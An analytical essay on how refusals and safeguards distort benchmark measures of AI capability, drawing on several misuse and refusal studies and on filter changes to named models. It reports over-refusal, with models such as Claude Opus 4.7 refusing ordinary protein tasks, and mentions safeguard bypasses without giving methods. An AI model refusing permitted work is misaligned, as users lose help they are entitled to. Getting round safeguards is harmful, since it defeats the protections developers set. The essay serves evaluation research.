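For some questions about misuse, we want to know what a person would get just by asking. The Safety Gap Toolkit, which Dombrowski and colleagues released in July 2025, estimates this by multiplying the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about related but mostly harmless knowledge. The toolkit treats the option the model rates most likely as its answer, so a refusal can't lower the accuracy figure.

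They applied the toolkit to two families of open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These models are far behind today's, but the results show how willingness and knowledge can affect a model's score in opposite ways. The table gives some of the biology results. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the last column uses the highest-scoring version with safeguards disabled.

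| Model | WMDP accuracy | Dangerous requests answered | Product | Product with safeguards disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 18% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 39% | 32% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 3% | 68% |

With safeguards in place, the least knowledgeable model in the table ranks first and the most knowledgeable ranks fourth out of five. With safeguards disabled, the 1.5B model drops to last. Accuracy barely changed, so the safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. (The 405B figure in the last column may be too low, because the researchers couldn't try all of their techniques on a model that large.)

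Dombrowski and colleagues list several limits. They studied only two model families, both with fairly light safeguards. The product is also only a proxy. It combines a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its accuracy on harmless ones, so it overstates the risk if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. Guessing also raises scores. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25%, so the 1.5B model's 67% corresponds to knowing perhaps 56% of the answers.

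The ranking with safeguards in place suits a person who types a request into an unmodified model and gives up when it refuses. But a determined attacker can modify an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing open-weight models only with their safeguards intact understates the risk of releasing them. When the concern is a determined attacker, an open-weight model should be judged on its ability, regardless of how often it refuses.

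Attackers can reach closed models only through the developer's service, so the delivered score on dangerous requests is a fair measure for as long as the safeguards hold. But the safeguards sometimes fail. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, the organisation behind the toolkit, found hundreds of ways to get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many topics. The article also points out that a developer can repair a closed model after such a discovery but can't recall an open-weight one.

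By this reasoning, CyberDualEval's ranking on risky requests is roughly right for judging misuse by ordinary users. The open-weight models refused almost nothing, so their delivered scores are close to their ability under that set-up. The closed models' zeros show what a customer could get by asking directly. Of these ten models, the open-weight ones would therefore give an attacker the most help on request, even if some of the closed ones are more capable. A government can't use this ranking to judge what would happen if someone stole a closed model's parameters.

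An attacker can also choose among models, so one model's refusals may do little to reduce the total help available. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind SecureBio's test of 52 models, examined which of 398 risky biology prompts at least one model would answer. The most permissive model, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 95.2% of them by itself, and adding five more models raised the figure only to 97.5%. SecureBio concludes that the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

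I think this conclusion is right about information that older models already have, but not about everything. BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer but doesn't check whether the answer is correct. Open-weight models are also some months behind the frontier, so a strict closed model can still withhold help that only frontier models can give.

### Does open mean permissive?

Recent open-weight models generally refuse less than closed ones, though there are exceptions in both groups. In the BioTIER tests, all the open-weight models fell in the lower half of the range of refusal rates on risky prompts. The strictest of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, while eight of Anthropic's closed models refused more than 90%.

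Several open-weight models have refused a great deal:

- Llama 3.1 405B turned down 97% of the dangerous biology requests in the toolkit study, and the 8B version turned down practically all of them.
- gpt-oss 120B refused more of BioTIER's risky prompts than some closed models did, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%), Claude Sonnet 4 (28.1%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 models (about 9% to 12%).
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the protein-research prompts used by Weidener and colleagues.

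Permissive closed models are as easy to find as permissive open-weight ones. The Grok models are examples, and so is GPT-5.6 Terra, which accepted nine in ten demonstration requests in the security test. In the molecular-biology tests by Liu and colleagues, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about as rarely as the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

Refusal rates can differ sharply even among one company's models. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 never refused on any of their three tasks, while Claude Opus 4 refused in more than half of its attempts at designing DNA fragments. Marshall and colleagues found a similar split among Claude models and attribute it to Anthropic's practice of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models.

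Refusal rates also depend on the choice of prompts. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks but 33.4% of BioTIER's risky prompts. Part of that difference may come from BioTIER's scoring, which treats a vague or generic answer as a refusal, so a model that doesn't know the details can be counted as refusing.

Refusal rates seem to depend more on whether a filter stands between the user and the model than on whether the model's weights are open. In CyberDualEval, filters produced nearly all of the closed models' refusals. The closed models might still have refused without the filters, but we can't tell, because a filter that acts first hides what the model would have done.

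When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found that its refusal rate on risky prompts had risen from 45.5% in May 2026 to 73.5% in July. Google's filters produced none of the refusals in May and almost all of them in July.

Open-weight models can have filters too when people use them through a hosting company. All ten of MiMo's refusals in CyberDualEval came from its host's filter, so a user running the same weights privately wouldn't have encountered them. Reports of an open-weight model's refusal rate should therefore name the host.

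CyberDualEval also can't show that openness caused the contrast. All three open-weight models came from Chinese companies, and all seven closed ones came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The contrast could instead be due to a difference between the countries, or just to the policies of those two companies.

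## Do refusal policies follow the country or the developer?

RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, is better than CyberDualEval for separating a country's influence from a company's. Twelve of its 19 models come from seven American companies, six from five Chinese companies, and one from the French company Mistral.

### How RefusalBench works

The protein-research prompts cover eight kinds of task, such as designing an enzyme or writing an analysis script, and come in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task and its framing stay the same, and only the target protein changes:

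- The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein.
- The borderline version concerns a protein that carries some biological risk.
- The dual-use version concerns a high-risk target, for example one from a pathogen on a government control list.

If a model helps with the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, the type of task can't be the reason.

Each of the 19 models received each of the 141 prompts five times, for a total of 13,395 requests, six of which failed. Three other AI models then graded each reply on a five-step scale: full help, partial help, indirect refusal (deflecting or answering a different question), direct refusal, and no usable answer. No judge graded a model from its own company. Replies that a provider's filter had blocked automatically counted as direct refusals.

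A low refusal rate on benign prompts could mean that a model distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones, or that it never refuses anything. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote 15 more prompts that openly ask for help with something harmful, and expected a well-behaved model to refuse at least 95% of the time. Eight models met that threshold, seven of them American and one Chinese (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6). DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts.

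### The result by country

Weidener and colleagues compared countries on the benign prompts, where real biological danger can't explain a refusal. The median refusal rate was 4.3% for the US models and 1.5% for the Asian ones, all from Chinese companies. They then used a rank test on ten US and six Asian models to compare how often a model from one group refuses more than a model from the other. The test gave p = 0.393, meaning that if country made no difference, a US lead at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

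This comparison failed to detect a difference, which is much weaker than showing that the countries are alike. Comparing ten models with six gives only 60 pairs, and the US model would have to refuse more in about 46 of them to bring p below 0.05. The published uncertainty interval runs from the US model refusing more in about 78% of pairs to the Asian model refusing more in about 70%. The only European model in the data is Mistral Large 3, which refused 0.4% of benign prompts.

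The US group also splits in two. Four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused between 32% and 77% of the benign prompts, and every other US model refused 4.3% or less. Because no model falls between 4.3% and 32%, adding or removing one model can move the median a lot. The US median is 4.3% for all eleven models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which the researchers added later and left out of the rank test. For the ten models in the test, the median is 18.3%.

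The differences within each country are far larger than any plausible difference between them:

| Model | Country | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | US | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 6.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
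| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | US | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with DeepSeek V3.2 would suggest that American models are very strict and Chinese ones very permissive, but comparing Amazon Nova Pro with Kimi K2.6 would suggest the opposite.

### What the odds ratio for Anthropic means

Refusals depended much more on the developer than on the country, at least for Anthropic. In a regression that also accounted for the type of task and the risk level, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other models.

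The overall ratio of 21 compares the odds of refusal, not the refusal rates. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time and the others 12.9%, so Anthropic's rate was about 3.4 times as high and its odds about 5 times as high. On borderline prompts, the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, which makes the odds about 68 times as high. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt, so their odds there are infinite. Without the dual-use prompts, the overall odds ratio falls to 13.

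When the researchers grouped the replies by prompt, the 95% interval for the ratio of 21 ran from 15 to 30. Grouping them by model gives a wider interval of 6 to 78, and even a ratio of 6 is a large effect. The wider interval is the right one here because the 12,684 replies in the regression came from only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. Another thousand replies from Claude Opus 4.7 would add almost no information about how a different company's model behaves.

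The ratio applies to Anthropic's whole service, not just the models' parameters. Weidener and colleagues point out that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a filter with a few standard responses. However, their procedure automatically assigned that code to every reply that a filter had blocked, so the shared code is weaker evidence of standard responses than it seems.

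In a more convincing follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt, the background instructions that a model receives before the user's request, on 36 of the prompts. Telling Amazon Nova Pro to decline anything that might be harmful raised its refusal rate from zero to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% whatever the instructions were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all borderline and dual-use prompts even when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher, and with those instructions its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. A filter that reacts to the subject of a request and ignores the context would behave much like this. In one part of its refusal benchmark, LatchBio similarly found that filters blocked 40% of all tasks before the model could decide whether to answer, and the models themselves refused another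 20%.

RefusalBench gives much less support to the broader idea that every developer has its own consistent policy. Most companies in the test had only one or two models, and models from the same company often had different refusal rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% of the prompts, while its smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 20.7%. Models from different companies also refuse different kinds of task. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the scripting tasks, whereas three of the four Claude models refused under 50% of them, their lowest rate in any category. A benchmark with many scripting tasks would therefore penalise GPT-5.5 more than those three Claude models, although GPT-5.5 refused fewer prompts overall.

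### Two weak points in RefusalBench

The paper defines its main measure, "strict refusal", in three ways. In the methods section, it includes direct refusals and replies with no usable answer. In the results section and the public results table, it includes direct and indirect refusals. In a supplement, it includes all three. The definitions give similar rates across the whole test (30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%), but the rates for single models can differ a lot. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31%, 42% or 46%, depending on the definition. DeepSeek R1's rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement, probably because R1 often gave no usable answer.

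The inconsistency may also have affected the country test. In the published table of benign refusal rates, the US model refuses more often in 38 of the 60 pairs, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. The reported p-value of 0.393 corresponds to 33 pairs, and neither value is close to 0.05.

The figure for Kimi K2.6 is a bigger problem, because BioTIER's results contradict it. The model refused more than 90% of prompts about harmless human proteins in RefusalBench, but when Marshall and colleagues tested it for BioTIER in June 2026, it refused fewer than 30% of dangerous biology prompts and answered about 98% or more of the benign ones. The two tests agree well on Anthropic's models. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 all refused more than 94% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER.

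Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so both teams should have tested the same parameters. The difference could come from the prompts, which are design tasks in RefusalBench and mostly questions in BioTIER. It could also come from the system prompt or from a filter run by the company hosting the model. Nobody has published a test that would settle this, so 94.6% is best read as the result of one set-up.

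The country result depends heavily on Kimi K2.6, which refused more benign prompts than the US model in each of its ten pairs. If its true refusal rate on benign prompts were about 1%, as BioTIER suggests, the US model would refuse more in 46 of the 60 pairs, and p would fall just below 0.05. RefusalBench would then have reported that American models refuse more harmless biology requests than Chinese ones.

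Even that result would mostly be due to Anthropic's models. Without the four Claude models, the US model would refuse more in only 22 of the remaining 36 pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

In BioTIER, refusal rates on dangerous prompts do differ by country. The eight Chinese models refused between 5.6% and 33.4% of these prompts. Among the American companies' leading models in May, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%, Grok 4.20 80.2%, GPT-5.5 67.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.5%. However, Marshall and colleagues class all eight Chinese models as open-weight, and the American open-weight models had much closer refusal rates. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models refused 47.1% and 37.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B refused less than 30%. The three Mistral models, which are neither American nor Chinese, refused about 10%. The lack of filters around open-weight models could explain the pattern as easily as anything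 about China.

### Political questions

The evidence for a country effect is much stronger on politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, February 2026) tested models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, the study covered nine models, and the Chinese ones refused 30% to 60% of the questions, while the Western ones refused 0% to 3%.

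Pan and Xu argue that neither the ability of Chinese models to answer such questions nor the market their developers cater to can fully explain the gap, because it shrinks when the questions are less sensitive.

National law is also an obvious reason for refusal policies to follow the country. Chinese law requires AI services to censor, and *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards as strict and hard to comply with. Companies must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it to the public, and CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had been registered by November 2025. Marshall and colleagues note that biology safeguards, by contrast, are largely voluntary. We should expect policies to differ widely between companies in the same country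 unless the government sets one policy for all of them.

Refusal rates vary with the language of the prompt as well as the model's country of origin. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But Claude and GPT models also refused more often when the prompt was in Chinese, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. In some of the replies that the study counted as refusals, the model said it didn't know the person, so not all of them indicate censorship.

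American models can also be more cautious about authoritarian governments than about democratic ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies with the same political prompts about ten countries, five of which have restrictive speech laws. The researchers were working from Australia, yet American models sometimes behaved as if those countries' restrictions applied. According to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), major US models often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise leaders of democracies.

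Political refusals are also harder to count. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models usually decline openly in English but often deflect in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. These deflections made up 23% of the Chinese-language political answers and 2% of the English ones. A tester who looks only for explicit refusals would miss them, and on a factual test they would look like wrong answers from a model that doesn't know the facts.

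### When refusals lower a Chinese model's score

In the biology and security tests, refusals mostly cost American models points. A result from DeepSeek shows that they can also cost a Chinese model points on a test of factual knowledge. Chinese SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model R1, gives these scores:

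| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | English SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.4% | 28.4% |

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3. R1 did better than V3 on the English test but worse on the Chinese one. The company attributes the lower Chinese score mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training, and writes that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

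If DeepSeek's estimate is right and the safety training did no other damage, refusals therefore lowered R1's score by more than 6 points. If the refusals were unrelated to difficulty, R1 must have refused at least 9% of the questions (63.7 ÷ 70 = 0.91). The lost points put R1 behind V3, which it would otherwise have beaten, and cut its lead over GPT-4o from more than 11 points to 5. An American model that scored 66% would have ranked above R1 even if it could answer fewer of the questions.

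These models are almost two years old, and the paper doesn't say whether the refused questions were political. That is a plausible guess because the problem appeared on the Chinese test, but safety training covers other subjects too. Still, the example shows that refusals can make a Chinese model seem less knowledgeable than it is, just as they make an American one seem less skilled at biology.

### What a comparison of the US and China must control for

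The choice of subjects can determine which model scores higher. Suppose an American and a Chinese model would each solve 80% of any set of questions if it refused none. The American model refuses 60% of biology questions, the Chinese one refuses 45% of questions about Chinese politics, and neither refuses anything else. On a test of 100 questions with 20 on biology and none on Chinese politics, the American model scores 70.4% and the Chinese one 80%. If the 20 biology questions are replaced with 20 on Chinese politics, the American model scores 80% and the Chinese one 72.8%. A fair comparison should therefore report results for each sensitive subject separately. It should also separate results by language, because the same model may answer in English and deflect in Chinese.

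Testers also need to access the models in comparable ways. If they run a Chinese model's parameters on a private computer but call an American model through its developer's filtered service, they are comparing access methods as much as countries. It would be cleaner to compare open-weight models from both countries, run on the same host with the same system prompt, or closed models from both. However, the large tests of hacking and biology, CyberDualEval and BioTIER, don't yet include a closed Chinese model. The same concern about access applies to the US government's evaluations of Chinese models.

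Refusal rates also depend on when a model is tested, because providers change their filters without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues saw the refusal rate on dangerous prompts fall by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 points for Grok 4.20 between May and July 2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter. A Chinese model tested in May and an American one tested in July could therefore differ only because of when they were tested.

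A national average needs many developers, and it shouldn't treat several models from one company as independent. Averaging the benign refusal rates in RefusalBench gives 22.2% for the US and 16.8% for Asia. Without Anthropic, the US figure drops to 9.9%, and without Kimi K2.6, the Asian figure drops to 1.9%.

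## When a new version scores lower, has its ability fallen?

Researchers argued over this question in the summer of 2023, when many ChatGPT users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. Some scores moved by tens of percentage points. Accuracy on questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

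Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do only once per model. They then regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, so a worse answer to one prompt doesn't show that the model has lost the capability.

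### What changed in GPT-4

The results from the later version of the study by Chen and colleagues have several different causes:

| GPT-4 result | March | June | What changed in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% | More refusals |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | More refusals |
| Prime numbers identified correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | June version skipped the working |
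| A second arithmetic task | 83.6% | 35.2% | June version skipped the working |
| Programs that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | June version added text around the code |
| Programs that ran after removal of that text | 52% | 70% | Better code |
| Questions needing several look-ups | 1.2% | 37.8% | March version often used the wrong format |

Only the first two rows involve refusals. They record whether the model answered, not whether it was right, so they can't show a loss of ability. A model shouldn't answer the sensitive questions directly, so the June version did better by that standard.

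The June version had improved at programming but scored lower because it put formatting marks around its programs, and the website that checked the programs rejected them. Formatting may also have exaggerated the gain on look-up questions. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March version found the right answer, but the surrounding software couldn't read it.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The study originally used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-primes and found that the March version labeled almost every number prime, while the June version labeled almost none prime, so they concluded that both were guessing. But when Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, the March version still scored 84.0%.

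Different test numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out non-primes with a factor below 30. About 95% of the non-primes in the relevant range have such a factor, and the March version could spot at least some of the easy ones, such as even numbers.

Most of the fall seems to come from the model no longer writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 9 points instead of 33.

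The June version attempted the questions and did no better than chance, so correcting for refusals wouldn't have raised its score. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. However, their written reply doesn't give a prompt that restored the June version's accuracy on primes. It shows that the study was weak evidence of lost capability, but not that none was lost. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

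### Three versions of Claude Opus

Refusals play a much larger part in a recent case. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues sent the same protein-research prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus and found these refusal rates:

| Target protein | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (ordinary human protein) | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
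| Dual-use (high-risk) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused, judging by the majority of replies to each prompt. Twenty-one of the 23 concerned ordinary human proteins. The extra refusals brought no gain on the dual-use prompts, because the older versions already refused all of them.

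Suppose someone used these prompts to track progress in biology and counted refusals as failures. If each version could solve 80% of the benign tasks, and refusals were unrelated to difficulty, the scores would be 53.7%, 53.4% and 18.7%. Skill in biology would seem to have dropped by almost two thirds between Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Even a large improvement in ability might not have prevented the score from falling. Opus 4.7 answered only 23.4% of the benign prompts, so it would have scored only 23.4% even if every answer was correct. Opus 4.6 would have scored higher than that with any ability above about 35%. On the dual-use prompts, all three versions would score zero, however much their abilities differed.

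Other evidence suggests that ability didn't collapse. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in the biological capabilities most relevant to misuse. This assessment is the developer's own and covers only part of biology, but it is hard to reconcile with a two-thirds drop in ability.

The size of the false decline would depend on the prompts. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of BioTIER's benign and near-boundary questions, and Sonnet 4.6 answered slightly fewer. The other strict Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. A drop from that range to Opus 4.7's rate would lower a delivered score by only about a tenth.

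Because Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in May 2026, their results may not show how strictly Anthropic served each version at launch.

### How a trend can point the wrong way

Developers often add safeguards because a model has become more capable, so refusals can lower a model's scores as its ability grows. Random changes in refusal rates would only make the trend noisier. In BioTIER, Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of dangerous prompts, and the Gemini 3 generation refused about 45% to 54%. OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused about 11% to 26%, and its GPT-5 series about 47% to 73%.

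On a test made of similar prompts, a Gemini 3 model would need 1.6 to 2 times the ability of a Gemini 2.5 model to match the older model's delivered score. A new model could therefore be more capable on hazardous topics without scoring higher.

The following example uses four versions of an imaginary model and assumes that refusals are unrelated to difficulty. In the last column, the evaluator tests the first three versions as released to the public, then gets access to the fourth with its safeguards disabled.

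| Version | Ability | Refusal rate | Score of the public version | Score if safeguards are off for version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 72% | 30% | 50.4% | 72% |

From version 1 to version 3, ability rises by 20 points, but the public score falls by one. The score drops between versions 2 and 3 because version 3's ability is 1.17 times version 2's, but the share of questions it answers is only 0.78 times as large. To score above version 2, version 3 would have had to refuse less than 23% of the questions.

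The last column has the opposite error. The score jumps by 23 points between versions 3 and 4, although ability rises by only 2. The other 21 points come from refusals, which lowered version 3's score but stopped affecting the series when the evaluator changed the test. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that AI progress had suddenly accelerated. The 72% correctly measures version 4's ability, but version 3 should be listed at 70% for the comparison.

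### Fable 5 before and after its suspension

A model's score can also fall when its developer changes only the filters. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and gotten it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and said blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8. The post doesn't mention any change to Fable 5 itself.

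Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives results from before and after the suspension:

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration (building software) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability (debugging from system records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (professional-services work) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Debugging accounts for about nine tenths of the points lost on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, and Anthropic said the classifier would affect debugging, among other work. The professional-services score barely changed. A general loss of ability would probably have lowered that score too, so the new classifier is the more likely cause. Mercor suggests that the returning model has trouble diagnosing faults, but the same pattern would appear if the classifier flagged those tasks more often.

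Sending tasks to Opus 4.8 could have caused a 19-point drop, but confirming this would take a count of the diverted tasks. Mercor gives Opus 4.8 an overall APEX-SWE score of 45.3%. If it did about that well on the debugging part, sending it every debugging task would lower the debugging score by about 24 points. Anthropic would therefore have had to divert roughly 80% of the tasks to cause a 19-point drop, assuming they were of typical difficulty. If the new filter had instead blocked tasks outright, and Mercor had scored them as failures, blocking 28% would have been enough.

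On the coding benchmark BridgeBench, the debugging score reportedly fell much further, from 86.2 to 25.9. Routing alone is a poor explanation for this drop. If Fable 5 does at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the tasks it keeps, and the handover loses nothing, their combined score can't be lower than Opus 4.8 would score alone. Opus 4.8 would therefore have to score 25.9 or less on tasks where Fable 5 had scored 86.2, a far wider gap than on Mercor's benchmark.

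Outright blocking fits the drop better. It was the default for requests through the API, and if the test scored each blocked task as zero, blocking about 70% of typical tasks would produce the whole drop. A fault in the test software could also produce it. Telling these explanations apart would require the record of which model answered each task and Opus 4.8's own score on the same tasks.

Preference votes on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, reportedly stayed mostly flat after Fable 5 returned. This is compatible with a sharp drop in its score on a debugging test, because most everyday conversations contain little that a cybersecurity filter would block. The flat votes are therefore some evidence against a general decline, but little evidence about debugging.

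### One name, several test conditions

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters again in August, this time making them less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about health and basic biology, but the company still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

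If biology blocks had lowered Fable 5's score on some test by 20 points in June, and the update removed 85% of those blocks evenly across the test, the score would rise by about 17 points without any new ability. By August, the fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A score that includes fallback answers could therefore rise for either reason without any change in Fable 5's own ability.

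Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July with the same prompts and grading they had used in May, and found that refusal rates had changed enough to reorder the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from the least strict of the four to the second strictest, behind Opus 4.8, whose refusal rate on dangerous prompts stayed at 95%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran every prompt ten times in each month.

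On a capability test with prompts like BioTIER's dangerous ones, these changes would have roughly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's delivered score and raised GPT-5.5's by about 45%. On harmless biology questions, all four models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier answer rates. The filter changes could therefore badly distort a trend measured on hazardous biology questions while barely affecting scores on an ordinary biology benchmark.

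SecureBio recommends frequent testing because safeguards can change from one day to the next. Its summary lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models that became less strict, but the paper's figures are for GPT-5.5. Such slips matter when readers have only a model's name to identify what was tested.

A developer can change the model as well as its filters without changing the name. When LatchBio tested Grok 4.6, it found that the version xAI was then serving was significantly better than earlier versions at refusing disguised dangerous tasks while completing routine ones. Nearly all of that version's refusals came from the model rather than a filter, so xAI may have changed the model itself. If it did, a difference between two "Grok 4.6" scores could reflect a change in ability as well as in refusals.

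New versions can also have looser safeguards. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on web-development tasks and noted that it "does security work now". If Fable 5 refused some of the same tasks, part of any improvement in score would come from looser safeguards rather than greater ability.

### When a refusal looks like an answer

So far, a tester could at least see which questions a model had refused. OpenAI made this harder with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. The model chooses between three kinds of reply:

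- a full answer to a harmless request;
- a "safe completion", which gives general information but leaves out details that someone could use to cause harm;
- a refusal that explains the reason and, where possible, suggests a safer alternative.

During training, the reward for each reply to a safety-related request is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful. General advice or a useful alternative can get a high reward, so training favours those replies when a full answer would break the rules.

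One of the paper's examples is a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was neutrally worded, but refused in one sentence when the wording sounded more suspicious. Given the neutral wording, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

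Human reviewers compared GPT-5's and o3's replies to 2,000 prompts, most of them on sensitive topics. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, against 85% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but a comparison in which only the safety training differed gave similar results.

Benchmark scores can be misleading because a partial answer can be wrong without looking like a refusal. Suppose two versions of a model are each able to solve 70 of 100 questions. The old version refuses 20 typical questions outright, and the new one answers the same 20 with general advice that leaves out the required detail.

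| Version | Refusals counted | Correct answers | Accuracy excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 56 | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| New | 0 | 56 | 56 of 100 (56%) |

The delivered score and the underlying ability are both unchanged. But a tester who leaves out refusals would report a 14-point fall in accuracy, because the new version's withheld answers look like mistakes. Judging by the refusal count, the new version would seem more willing to help, even though it withholds the key detail on the same questions.

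The result therefore depends on how graders treat partial answers. Partial answers made up 15.8% of all replies in RefusalBench, and counting them as refusals would raise the overall refusal rate from 31.5% to 47.3%. Searching for standard refusal phrases can also miss hedged refusals. In a check of 150 replies, it missed four that the panel of AI judges had caught.

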